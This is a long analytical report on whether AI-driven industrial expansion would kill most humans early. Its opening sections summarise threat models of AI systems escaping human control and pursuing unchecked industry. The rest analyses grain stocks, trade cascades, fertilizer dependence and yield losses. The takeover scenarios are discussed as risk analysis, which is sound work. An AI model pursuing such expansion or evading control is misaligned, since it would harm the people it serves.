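# How little planetary disruption would suffice to kill most humans

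## The claim and how to measure it

One danger that researchers attribute to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is industrial expansion without regard for people. In the usual version, AI systems no longer under human control run mines, power plants and factories, and use the output to build more of them. The systems have some other aim, and human deaths are a by-product. If the expansion never stopped, it would end in planetary conversion, in which industry would use most of Earth's surface or matter and nobody could live on what remained.

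Several people who worry about this also expect most humans to die long before conversion is complete, because harvests, fresh water and a tolerable climate would fail under much smaller changes. This claim is largely physical. It depends on how far, and for how long, temperature, sunlight, air, land, water or living systems would have to change before billions of people starved, and most of the evidence comes from agronomy and climate science. Below, "disruption" means a change in any of these things with a stated size and duration, such as a 5 °C fall in temperature lasting three years. "Ecological collapse" counts as a disruption only if it is described with those figures.

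*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site written by specialists and volunteers, gives a short version of the argument. It grants that humans are resilient and that even a global nuclear war probably would not kill everyone. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, objected that an AI would have little reason to attack the large populations in remote and harsh places. The article answers that those populations would still have to live with the side effects of the AI's industry, which could grow exponentially once the AI had uncontested control. That growth would not be confined to one area, as a bomb blast is, or slowed by immunity, as a disease is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, makes a related case in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and Ryan Greenblatt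 of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists industrial expansion among the routes to mass death in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions boiling the oceans for coolant and "ecophagy", Robert Freitas's word for the consumption of an ecosystem.

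Most of these examples describe the late stages of the process. AISafety.info describes scenarios in which industry covers the Earth with data centres and scorches it with waste heat, cools it almost to absolute zero, or takes it apart for raw materials. Any of these would clearly be fatal. It is harder to tell whether a tenth or a hundredth as much disruption would kill most people, and the claim about timing depends on the answer.

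### Five premises

Taken apart, the claim needs the following:

1. (Thin reserves) Billions of people live on a continuous flow of food, water and industrial goods, with little in reserve.
2. (Fragility) Modest physical changes can cut that flow by half or more.
3. (Early damage) Unchecked industrial expansion would cause such changes early, while most of the planet was still unconverted.
4. (Open gap) Stores and adaptation would not make up the loss for most people.
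5. (No refuge) No refuge, meaning a place whose inhabitants could survive a catastrophe that kills most people elsewhere, would outlast the disruption.

The word "unchecked" contains a further assumption that such an expansion happens and that nothing stops it. Whether this is true depends on the goals AI systems would have and what they would give up by restraining themselves, which can't be determined from agronomy.

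The premise that reserves are thin is the easiest to check, since it concerns inventories. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed review of what could kill everyone, cites the astronomer Martin Rees's point that a catastrophe that broke power and food supply chains would quickly make cities uninhabitable. How quickly depends on how much grain, fuel and fertilizer is stored, and on who holds it.

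The fullest statement of the case for fragility in writing about AI is in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They list what a human body requires of its surroundings: oxygen, liquid water, air and drink free of noxious compounds, tolerable radiation, pressure and temperature, and complex digestible food. Machines can work without any of these. Critch and Krueger grant that any particular route to an unsurvivable Earth is unlikely, but argue that the chance of some route is much higher because there are so many conditions to violate. That is a fair reason to examine several kinds of disruption, but it gives little support to the claim that a modest disruption would suffice, because the list doesn't include how far each condition can move before people die. People live on mountains where each breath holds much less oxygen than at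 sea level, while wheat in flower has a far narrower margin. Some ecological evidence also weighs against fragility. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a 2018 survey by Kareiva and Carranza, who found growing scepticism that biodiversity loss threatens human existence and argued that civilisation would survive unless something like 90% of biodiversity disappeared.

This argument differs from similar ones in its premise of early damage, the claim that harvests fail before the planet's conversion is finished. A more common version appears in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), which also starts from humans' dependence on their bodies and environment, and adds that a powerful optimiser could modify or dismantle almost anything in that environment for resources. But its hypothesis is about the limit, where optimisation becomes extreme and extinction follows. A reader could accept every step of that reasoning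 and still think that a planet one-fifth converted would feed everybody. Critch and Krueger offer an analogy that fits early damage, in which a virus kills a large organism as a side effect of taking its cells apart to copy itself. The host usually dies with most of its cells intact. Only physical evidence can settle whether the Earth resembles the host in this respect.

The open-gap premise concerns how people would respond to the loss. They could eat the grain that now goes to livestock, plant hardier crops, or turn to resilient foods, such as seaweed or protein grown from natural gas, which producers could make at scale when ordinary farming fails. Much depends on how long the disruption lasts and whether factories and power grids still serve people during it.

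### Most people, or everyone

This report distinguishes three outcomes. In a collapse with recovery, states, trade and industry break down over much of the world, fewer than half of all people die, and the survivors or their descendants rebuild. "Most humans die" means that more than half of the people alive at the time die, which today would be over four billion deaths, but enough survive to sustain a population, whether or not they rebuild. Extinction means that no humans are left, or too few to sustain a population. Side-effect extinction is extinction caused by industry pursuing some other aim.

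Other writers define these terms differently, which makes published probabilities hard to compare. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the forecasting contest defined "catastrophe" as any event that killed more than 10% of the population within five years, and "extinction" as any fall in the population to below 5,000. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve "extinction" for the disappearance of every living human, and treat the loss of the ability to reproduce as a different event that needs its own biological assumptions. They also count permanent loss of human influence as a separate endpoint, but people could lose control of their future and remain well fed, so that outcome falls outside an argument about food and climate.

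The first four premises together give "most humans die", and a little arithmetic on food shows how. People need about 2,100 kilocalories a day on average, the figure that humanitarian agencies use when they plan emergency rations (a kilocalorie is the "calorie" of everyday speech). Let F be the food that farms still produce, S what comes out of stores and A what adaptation adds, each in kilocalories per day for every person alive at the start. Then the largest share of humanity that the food could keep alive is

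(F + S + A) / 2,100

and most humans die if this stays below one half, that is, if the total stays under 1,050, for longer than bodies can hold out. Fragility and early damage bring F down, thin reserves make S run out, and the open-gap premise keeps A small. The formula gives the best case, in which someone allots the food so as to save as many people as possible. Equal shares would do worse, since a world in which everybody got 1,050 kilocalories would be a world in which nearly everybody slowly starved.

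The formula also shows a weakness in the fragility premise as it stands. The world's food supply today is close to 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, before household waste. Half of that would feed about 70% of people in the best case, so halving the supply would kill more than two billion people but could still fall short of "most". To kill most people, the loss would have to reach about 65%, or the remaining food would have to be badly distributed, as it generally is in famines.

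Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave some 830,000 people. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone predicting extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, since populations are scattered, their circumstances differ, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, well over half of humanity. Another team of modellers expects much less soot and milder effects, but even if the higher estimate is right, ÓhÉigeartaigh considers such a war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

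The step from most people to everyone therefore depends entirely on the no-refuge premise. The long survival of our ancestors is some evidence against that premise. From the track record of the genus *Homo*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports this figure along with Seth Baum's caution that it ignores the fragilities of modern civilisation. That caution matters most for the billions who depend on modern supplies. Small bands that gathered their own food did not need fertilizer plants, and some such groups would presumably cope again. The record is a poor guide to refuges for a different reason. After a natural disaster, soot and ash fall out of the sky within years, and a refuge needs to last only until then, but the disruption from an industry that kept growing would have no such end. The number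 of people a refuge must hold depends on the minimum viable population, the smallest group likely to persist for many generations.

### The units

Calories measure what reaches people. The remaining measures describe the physical change.

Global mean temperature is an average over the planet's whole surface and the whole year. A change in this average understates the change on land, where crops grow, because land warms and cools more than the ocean does. For scale, the world at the depth of the last ice age was roughly 6 °C colder than before industrialization.

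Averaged over day and night and all latitudes, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere, and about 185 reach each square metre of the ground. A drop of 20 watts per square metre at the ground is therefore a reduction of about 11%.

Parts per million (ppm) is the number of molecules of a gas in every million molecules of dry air. Carbon dioxide was about 280 ppm before industrialization and is now above 420. Oxygen is about 210,000 ppm, which suggests that industry would disturb the climate long before it used up enough oxygen to affect breathing.

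Doubling carbon dioxide from 280 to 560 ppm traps roughly 4 extra watts per square metre. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's summary, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the likely eventual warming at 2.5 to 4 °C. So a lasting shift of about 1% in the planet's energy budget changes its temperature by several degrees. Higher concentrations may cause more warming than this relation suggests. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites a model in which low-lying clouds break up at around 1,300 ppm and add another 8 °C, though the modellers stress that this result is very uncertain.

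Soot in the upper atmosphere is measured in teragrams (Tg). One teragram is one million tonnes, or about 2 milligrams per square metre if spread evenly over the globe. Even this small amount matters, because soot is dark and no rain washes it out at that height. Grain is also measured in teragrams. At about 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, a teragram of grain would feed some 4.6 million people for a year.

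### What "long before" means

If industry already occupies 1% of the planet's surface and its area doubles at a steady rate, it will cover the whole surface after about 6.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 100), so the time needed is proportional to the doubling time. The table also gives the time to grow from one square kilometre to 1% of the Earth's surface (about 5.1 million square kilometres), which takes 22.3 doublings.

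| Doubling time | From 1 km² to 1% of the surface | From 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (growth of 3% a year) | about 520 years | about 156 years |
| 1 year | about 22 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 month | about 22 months | 6.6 months |

"Long before" in the argument can only refer to the share of the planet that industry has taken, not to time. An expansion that has reached 1% of the planet has hardly begun by share, but more than three-quarters of the time it will take has already passed. If most people would die when industry had taken 5% of the planet, they would die about four doublings before the expansion ended, which could be a century or only a few months.

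Steady doubling is a simplification, since growth might slow as good sites and materials run short, or speed up with better machines. Harm also does not track area closely, because the heat and gases from a building spread far beyond its site and reach everyone.

The argument is strongest when expansion has a doubling time of perhaps one year or a few years. With a doubling time of a month, expansion from 1% to 100% takes less time than many households and governments could live on their stores, so people might still be eating last year's harvest when conversion reached them. They would still die, but not from the failure of farming, and the claim about timing would be nearly empty. With a doubling time of decades, farms would fail well before the end, but people would also have decades to adapt, and the open-gap premise becomes harder to defend.

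One escape that AISafety.info allows is that an AI might try to take over and be "stopped partway through". If most deaths would result from early damage, stopping the AI after it has disrupted 10% of the planet could be too late for most people, though not necessarily for everyone.

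## Grain stocks and trade: how long food lasts when supply stops

The premise that food reserves are thin is mostly about grain. Wheat, rice, maize and other cereals supply much of what people eat, directly or through animals, and they keep for years if they stay dry. Most other foods spoil much sooner, so most of the world's long-lasting food reserve is grain.

In its monthly release of 4 December 2026, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) put world cereal production for the year at 3,000 million tonnes and use in the 2026/27 season at 2,974 million. The world therefore uses almost a whole harvest every year and adds less than 1% of it to stocks. SANA, the Syrian state news agency, reported that FAO had also raised its forecast of stocks at the end of the season, in 2027, to a record 979.9 million tonnes, 2.1% more than the roughly 960 million in store when the season opened.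 A month earlier, FAO (2026) had forecast a similar rise of 1.8% and a stocks-to-use ratio (the grain in store at the end of a season divided by a year's use) of 32.4%.

### Two sums

Dividing 979.9 by 2,974 gives 0.33 of a year, or about 120 days. The stored grain would last that long if no more arrived and people kept using it at the current rate, including for cattle feed and ethanol.

The grain would last longer if people ate all of it themselves. At 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, the stocks hold about 413,000 kilocalories for each of 8.3 billion people, enough for 197 days at 2,100 kilocalories a day. An energy value of 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram, which is also defensible, gives about 190 days.

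Spread over one year, the stocks give about 1,130 kilocalories per person per day, slightly above the 1,050 below which most people would die. So even if farms produced nothing for a year and nobody adapted, perfect allocation of the grain could keep just over half of humanity alive. Spread over two years, it would feed about 27%. The premise that reserves are thin is therefore much stronger for a disruption lasting several years than for a single lost harvest.

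Nobody would allocate the grain perfectly, and the 120-day figure isn't a forecast either. Much of the difference is animal feed. FAO's *Food Outlook* (2025) forecasts that people will eat 547 million of the 803 million tonnes of wheat used in 2025/26, and animals 164 million. For coarse grains, which include maize, barley and sorghum, it forecasts 234 million tonnes for food and 927 million for feed. Animals therefore eat about 1,090 million tonnes of wheat and coarse grain a year, more than all the grain in store.

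People eat a little under 40% of cereals directly, judging by *Cereals*, a chapter of OECD projections for 2026–2035. If farmers slaughtered most of their livestock early, biofuel plants closed, and people kept eating grain at today's rate, the stocks would last roughly 300 days. But grain eaten directly supplies only about 1,400 kilocalories per person a day, so this works only if people can still get the rest of their diet.

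The 120-day figure is pessimistic in one respect, because each country counts its closing stocks just before the new harvest, and the world total adds up these national low points even though they fall on different dates. A country with one harvest a year holds nearly a year's extra supply just after reaping it. Farmers in the northern hemisphere harvest most of the world's grain between about June and October, so people would have far more food if farming stopped in November than if it stopped in May.

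Shops would run out of bread well before all the grain was gone, because some grain is always on ships, in mills or at the bottom of silos. In the 1970s FAO suggested that a safe level of stocks was about 17 or 18% of yearly use, including roughly 12% for these working stocks. If the same 12% applies today, working stocks are about 357 million tonnes, and the rest covers about 76 days of normal use. People could eventually eat the working stocks too, but by then deliveries would already be failing in many places.

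### Who holds the grain

The largest correction is for where the grain is held. *Market Monitor September 2026* (2026), from the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS), a joint service of ten international organisations, forecasts stocks for the world with and without China, and the difference is what China holds. The table uses the FAO forecasts of 4 September for wheat, maize and rice, which make up about nine-tenths of cereal stocks.

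| | World closing stocks (million tonnes) | China's share | Days of use, China | Days of use, rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 350 | 45% | 415 | 106 |
| Maize | 315 | 50% | 186 | 58 |
| Rice | 215 | 49% | 265 | 97 |
| All three | 881 | 48% | 259 | 81 |

China has about 17% of the world's people and nearly half of its stored grain. The rest of the world has enough grain for 81 days at current rates of use. If 12% of yearly use is again working stock, only about five weeks' worth of that grain is available to draw down.

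These numbers are uncertain because China doesn't publish its stocks and outsiders have to estimate them. The US Department of Agriculture's forecasts, which AMIS prints beside FAO's, put world stocks of the three grains at 749 million tonnes, about 130 million less than FAO's figure. On those forecasts, China holds 53% and the rest of the world has about 63 days' supply. A report by DeMoss, from the department's staff in China, forecasts Chinese maize stocks of 168 million tonnes at the end of 2026/27, close to what subtraction gives. Both sets of forecasts put about half of the grain in China, but they differ by several weeks on how long the rest of the world's stocks would last.

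Stocks can also reach a record because grain is stuck. FAO attributed most of the forecast rise to wheat accumulating in Russia and Ukraine, where disrupted exports kept farmers and traders from shipping it. The 979.9 million tonnes includes this wheat, but importers such as Egypt can't get it until it is shipped.

Countries with large stores of their own would have more time. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how a country might make food without outdoor crops, using the United States cut off from trade as its main case. The scenario assumes that infrastructure is undamaged, and the large American reserves give industry time to scale up other foods before the stores run out. Few other countries could count on that much time.

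### How many people live on imports

About 17% of the cereals the world produces cross a border, according to the OECD. It's harder to say how many people depend on this trade. *Spatial decoupling of agricultural production and consumption* (Fader, Gerten and colleagues, 2013) estimated that 16% of the world's population, then about 1.1 billion people, relied on international trade to meet their demand for farm products. A cruder calculation from current trade gives a similar number. Countries are expected to export about 258 million tonnes of wheat and rice this season, which at 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram would meet the full energy needs of about 1.2 billion people.

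Neither number is a count of people who would starve without trade. Imports rarely make up anyone's whole diet, but they supply part of the diet of a much larger number of people. Some importing countries could grow more if they had to, while others, such as Egypt and the Gulf states, have too little land or water.

Far fewer countries export grain than import it. The OECD projects that the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine will account for about 90% of maize exports in 2035, and Russia for about a quarter of wheat exports. India, Vietnam, Thailand, Pakistan and the United States already account for 77% of rice exports. Many countries can therefore lose part of their supply because of a bad year or a political decision in three or four others.

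### How export bans spread

Suppose a drought abroad raises the world price of rice. Traders in a country with plenty of rice can earn more by selling overseas, so the price at home rises too. Voters are angry, and the government bans exports. The home price falls, but the world market has lost a seller, so the world price rises again. Other exporters then face a worse version of the same problem, and importers start buying more than they need in case they can't buy later. Each government acts sensibly from its own point of view, but together they cause a shortage that the harvests alone would not have caused.

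This happened to rice in 2007–08, while world production was growing. India restricted exports of ordinary rice in October 2007, Vietnam and other exporters followed, and the Philippines placed very large orders at almost any price. The price of Thai rice, the usual benchmark, rose from under $400 a tonne to about $1,000 by the spring of 2008. *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (Martin and Anderson, 2012) estimated that governments' efforts to shield their home markets explained 45% of the rise in the world rice price between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30% of the rise for wheat. *Rethinking the global food crisis* (Headey, 2011) found that surges in demand for exports came before the price rises in wheat, maize and rice.

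In 2010, heat and drought cut Russia's wheat harvest by about a third, and the government banned grain exports from 15 August until July 2011. Ukraine introduced export quotas. The world's wheat harvest fell by only about 5%, but wheat prices rose by more than half within a few months. In February 2011 the World Bank estimated that higher food prices had pushed 44 million people into extreme poverty since June 2010.

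Neither episode reduced the world's food supply much, and trade recovered after both. The same happened with India's rice restrictions of 2022 and 2023. According to the OECD, rice prices fell to a nine-year low in October 2025, after India had lifted them. Governments impose bans readily, but they have also had good reasons to end them, mainly that their own farmers want to sell and that another harvest is coming. If a disruption cut every harvest for years, the second reason would disappear.

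### Models of lost trade

*Impact of the Ukrainian crisis on the global food security* (2023) models disruptions to the wheat trade among 170 countries, starting from 2019 trade flows. In the model, a country that loses imports first cuts its own exports to make up the loss, which passes the shortage to its customers. Its own supply falls only when it has no exports left to cut, so the shortage ends up in countries that import wheat but don't export it. Halving Ukraine's exports reduces the wheat reaching the world market by 3.8% and puts about 4.8 million more people, well under 0.1% of the world's population, below the minimum dietary energy requirement. Smaller and larger cuts give a range of 1 to 9 million.

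*International crop trade networks* (Burkholz and Schweitzer, 2019) models similar cascades for maize, rice, soy and wheat, using data from 176 countries over 21 years. Countries in this model also cover deficits by restricting exports. The networks became more prone to cascades over the period as they grew more complex, with more countries acting as producers or go-betweens. Both models leave out panic buying and price rises that put grain out of reach of the poor, which would make things worse. They also leave out most of the ways people adjust, such as eating a different grain.

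Trade handles a single exporter's failure well, because a drought in Russia usually coincides with a decent year in Canada or Australia. It helps far less when harvests fail together, which a change in the whole planet's climate makes more likely. *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues, 2018) calculates how often the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than 10% of their crop in the same year. The chance is practically nil in today's climate, 7% a year with 2 °C of warming, and 86% with 4 °C. The 4 °C figure is probably too high, because it assumes that farmers don't switch varieties or move their fields, but it is hard to dispute that the risk rises with warming.

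*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen to trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans after two disasters that reduce yields almost everywhere. In the first, 37 teragrams of soot from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan reduce sunlight. In the second, a loss of infrastructure reduces yields by a comparable amount. Most countries lose 50% to 100% of their imports in the soot scenario, mainly because the big exporters are in cool northern regions, where crops suffer most. Most lose 25% to 50% in the infrastructure scenario, which reduces yields more evenly.

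The difference between these results means that the same average loss can do very different damage to trade depending on where it falls. It also suggests caution about studies that assume the extreme, such as the nuclear winter study by Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), which assumes that food trade stops altogether. However, Jehn and colleagues count lost imports, not deaths, and their model has no export bans. A government that could still export half its usual amount might well decide to export nothing, which would make the extreme assumption the more realistic one.

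### Why a small shortage can kill millions

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that whether people eat during a famine depends on how much food they can legally obtain, which he called their entitlement to food. They can grow it, buy it with wages or the proceeds of goods they sell, or receive it from the state or relatives. Someone can lose this entitlement while the shops are full, if wages fall or prices rise far enough. The calculations so far leave this out and treat food as reaching people in proportion to the total supply.

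Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people out of about 60 million. Japan had occupied Burma the year before and cut off its rice, a cyclone had struck the coast in October 1942, and neighbouring Indian provinces had closed their borders to grain exports. Yet Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. The price of rice, however, nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943, as wartime spending in Calcutta pushed up demand and traders and households hoarded. Rural wages lagged far behind, and farm labourers and fishermen died in large numbers. Sharecroppers, who were paid in rice, did better, as did many workers in Calcutta, whose employers and government supplied subsidised grain.

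Other historians think Sen understated the shortage. The crop statistics of the time were poor, and Mark Tauger has pointed to a fungal disease that destroyed much of the winter rice in 1942. Cormac Ó Gráda also concludes that there was a real shortfall, which the authorities were unwilling to make up during the war. If they are right, Bengal is weaker evidence that famine can happen without a shortage. It still shows that who died depended on occupation and income, and that a modest loss of food could kill millions.

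Sen's argument also implies that a large loss of food need not cause a famine. Britain's food imports fell by about half during the Second World War, but nobody starved, because the government rationed food and farmers ploughed up pasture to grow crops that people could eat directly. Britain's shortage was several times as large as Bengal's but killed far fewer people. The number of deaths from a given loss of food therefore depends on whether there is a government able and willing to find the remaining food, move it and share it out.

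The estimate that it would take a loss of about 65% to kill most people assumes ideal sharing. Sen's work suggests that most people might die after a considerably smaller loss if governments broke down or chose to feed only their own citizens. But his evidence comes from regional famines in a world that had food to spare, so it isn't enough to determine whether the smaller figure is 60% or 30%.

### The record since 1961

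Stocks and trade have absorbed every shock to world food supply since 1961, when FAO's worldwide statistics begin. This is a serious objection to the view that the system is close to failure. Since then the population has grown from about 3 billion to 8.3 billion, and the world has come through oil crises, the collapse of the Soviet Union, a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine without running short of grain. Early in 2026 FAO expected the stocks-to-use ratio to reach its highest level since 2001. In its *Market Monitor February 2026* (2026), AMIS judged that the system could absorb moderate shocks but warned against taking this for granted.

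The objection is correct about the world total but less true of people's access to food. Famines killed many people in Bangladesh in 1974, in Ethiopia in 1983–85 and in Somalia in 2011, when world grain prices were high. The world had enough food in each of those years, but the people who died couldn't get it.

Since 1961, world cereal production has never fallen by more than about 5% in a single year, and later harvests soon made up the difference. If grain could go wherever it was needed and consumption stayed the same, today's stocks could cover a 5% loss for more than six years, a 10% loss for over three years, a 25% loss for about sixteen months, and a 65% loss for six months. Feeding less grain to livestock would make the stocks last considerably longer, and might be enough on its own to cover a loss of up to about a quarter for as long as the loss continued.

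The record justifies confidence about losses of 5% and reasonable hope about losses several times as large, because the buffers are big in comparison. It includes nothing like the loss of half the world's food over several years. Every recovery since 1961 also relied on normal harvests in other regions, which a global disruption would prevent.

If industry doubled every year and harvests failed early in its expansion, food stocks would run out long before industry covered the planet, and survival would depend on whatever people could still grow.

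Stocks are also a poor predictor of the next harvest. FAO expects world production of nitrogen fertilizer to decline in 2026, largely because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, yet it forecasts record grain stocks for the same season. Its chief economist, Maximo Torero Cullen, said in December that cereal markets "remain highly vulnerable to further shocks" and that the cost of inputs could reduce future harvests. Farmers who buy less fertilizer this year will have less grain to sell next year, and the stock figures will not reflect that loss until then.

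## Fertilizer, fuel and electricity: how many people industry feeds

Crops need nitrogen to make protein. Nitrogen makes up 78% of the air, but plants can't use it in that form. Some bacteria can convert it, including those that live on the roots of beans and clover. Until the twentieth century, farmers depended on these bacteria, manure, and a few natural deposits such as Chilean saltpetre. Factories now supply roughly half the nitrogen in harvested grain. Next year's harvest therefore depends on chemical plants, pipelines and ports, as well as the fuel and electricity that farms use.

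### From natural gas to protein

Synthetic nitrogen is fertilizer made from ammonia. Nearly all ammonia comes from the Haber–Bosch process, which the German chemist Fritz Haber patented in 1908 and Carl Bosch turned into an industry. It usually starts with natural gas, which is mostly methane:

1. Steam reacts with the methane over a catalyst and produces hydrogen and carbon monoxide. More steam turns the carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and releases more hydrogen.
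2. Nitrogen from the air combines with the hydrogen over iron, at high pressure and several hundred degrees, to form ammonia: N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃.
3. Many plants then combine the ammonia with the leftover carbon dioxide to make urea, a solid that is 46% nitrogen and easy to ship.
4. Farmers spread the urea on their fields, where soil microbes turn it into ammonium and nitrate, which roots can absorb.
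5. The crop builds the nitrogen into amino acids and then into protein. Protein is about 16% nitrogen, so each kilogram of nitrogen that reaches the grain becomes about 6 kilograms of protein.

*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that making ammonia takes 32 megajoules or more per kilogram of nitrogen, and about 1% of the world's primary energy in total. Natural gas isn't essential. China makes most of its ammonia from coal, and a plant could also get its hydrogen from water and electricity. But every route needs a working factory and a great deal of energy.

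Most of the nitrogen never ends up in food that people eat. According to Erisman et al., world agriculture used about 100 million tonnes of Haber–Bosch nitrogen in 2005, while people ate 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in crops, dairy products and meat. Rain washes some of the rest out of the soil, microbes return some to the air, and livestock excrete much of what they eat. Farmers waste nitrogen partly because it is cheap, so they could probably waste less if it became scarce.

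### Where "about half" comes from

The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil estimated in *Enriching the Earth* (2001) that about 40% of the world's people depended on synthetic nitrogen at the end of the twentieth century. He traced nitrogen from fertilizer to food. Synthetic fertilizer supplied roughly half of the nitrogen in crops, and crops supplied, directly or through animals, roughly three-quarters of the nitrogen in the protein people ate, with the rest coming from grazing land and fish. Multiplying the two shares gives a little under 40%.

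Erisman et al. estimated how many people the world could have fed without synthetic nitrogen, and concluded that 44% of people depended on it in 2000 and 48% in 2008. The 2008 figure can be roughly reproduced from three of their numbers. A hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, and they assumed that other improvements, such as better crop varieties, would have raised productivity by 20% without extra nitrogen. A hectare would then have supported 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.3 people in 2008, or 53% of the actual number, so about 47% of people depended on synthetic nitrogen.

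The 20% is an assumption that strongly affects the result. The dependent share would be about 34% if other improvements alone had raised productivity by 50%, and 56% if they had not raised it at all without nitrogen.

A later estimate using a different method gives a similar number. In *Global nitrogen budgets in cereals* (2016), Ladha, Tirol-Padre and colleagues added up the sources of nitrogen in the world's maize, rice and wheat from 1961 to 2010, and attributed 48% of the harvested nitrogen to fertilizer. The share today is probably higher, because farmers used far less fertilizer in the 1960s than in 2010. The 48% is a share of the nitrogen in grain, not of the people fed.

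Estimates that about half of humanity depends on synthetic nitrogen describe how much food the world grows with fertilizer, given what people eat and waste. They don't predict how many people would die without it, so they don't show that most would.

Changing diets would help most, because people could eat much of the grain that now goes to animals. Households and shops could throw away less food, and farmers could plant more beans and return more manure to the fields. Soils that have received fertilizer for decades also hold nitrogen that microbes release over several years, so yields would fall in stages, though they could still fall a long way. On the Broadbalk field at Rothamsted in England, wheat that has had no fertilizer or manure since 1843 yields about one tonne per hectare, compared with eight or more on the best-fertilized plots.

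Even if losing synthetic nitrogen halved the food supply, the remaining food could feed about 70% of people if it were shared ideally, so most would survive unless other inputs or food distribution also failed.

### Phosphate, sulphur, diesel and pesticides

Crops also need phosphorus, which comes from mined rock. Plants can hardly use the rock until a factory has treated it with sulphuric acid. According to The Indian Express' *As energy infra comes under attack in Russia & West Asia* (2026), 56% of the world's sulphur is a by-product of oil refining and 34% of natural gas processing, while only a tenth comes from mines. Fertilizer makers use about 60% of the 70 million tonnes consumed each year. A shortage of oil and gas therefore causes a shortage of phosphate, but this affects the harvest more slowly than a shortage of nitrogen does. Many soils hold phosphorus from past applications,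 so farmers there can skip a year or more with little loss of yield, though farmers on poor tropical soils usually can't.

Diesel runs tractors, combines and many irrigation pumps. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, put agriculture's use of oil products at 111 million tonnes of oil equivalent a year and the world's above-ground diesel stock at 147 million. If governments reserved all of that diesel for farming, it would last a little over a year. Pesticides come from the chemical industry, and no comparable reserve of them is on record, so Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that about a tenth of a year's supply would be in storage, the same share as for fertilizer.

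### Harvests without industry

The same study is the most detailed attempt to estimate how harvests would change after an infrastructure loss, meaning a widespread, lasting failure of electricity, fuel and industry that leaves the climate unchanged. Possible causes include an extreme solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that essential workers stay home.

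Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across and collected data on the yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat. They fitted a statistical model that relates yield to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, while allowing for climate and soil. Then they reduced the inputs to what would be left after the disaster and used the model to predict yields.

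In the first year, farmers still have fuel and about a tenth of their usual fertilizer and pesticides, but electric and diesel irrigation pumps have stopped. After the first year, these stocks are gone and farmers plough with cattle, one animal for every five hectares. The manure supplies about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare each year.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, once stocks are gone |
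|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Losses are smallest in Africa, at about 26%, because many farmers there already use few inputs. They are largest in North America and Oceania, at almost 48% in the later phase, and reach 75% in parts of Central Europe. Grain-exporting regions would therefore lose most, and importers would suffer even where their own fields were less affected.

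The importance of each input varies by crop. Cutting nitrogen use from the highest level to the lowest reduces modelled wheat and rice yields by about 45%. Removing irrigation reduces maize yields by 40%, removing pesticides reduces wheat yields by 39%, and removing machinery reduces soybean yields by 36%.

These figures probably underestimate the losses. The model compares fields as they are today and overestimates yields on the least productive ones. It leaves out seed supply, although most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year. It also predicts that rice would yield over 10% more without pesticides, which suggests that its estimate of their effect includes the effect of something else. Moersdorf and colleagues expect the real losses to be larger, and cite an earlier estimate of a 60% fall. The model predicts yield per hectare, so the total harvest would fall further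 if farmers without tractors left some of their land unplanted.

If the total food supply fell by 48%, about 1,560 kilocalories per person a day would remain, enough for 74% of people with ideal sharing. After a 60% fall, 1,200 would remain, enough for 57%. Eating animal feed could raise both figures. On these estimates, a complete loss of industry with an intact climate would leave enough food for most people, though only slightly more than half in the worse case. Whether most people survived would depend on transport, and Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that some transport would continue.

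### Electricity, food deliveries and drinking water

Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, simulated how a failure in the electricity grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport or the workforce spreads to the others. A refinery without power makes no diesel, for example, and trucks without diesel can't bring food to the people who would repair the grid. The researchers checked the simulation against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and then applied it to the United States.

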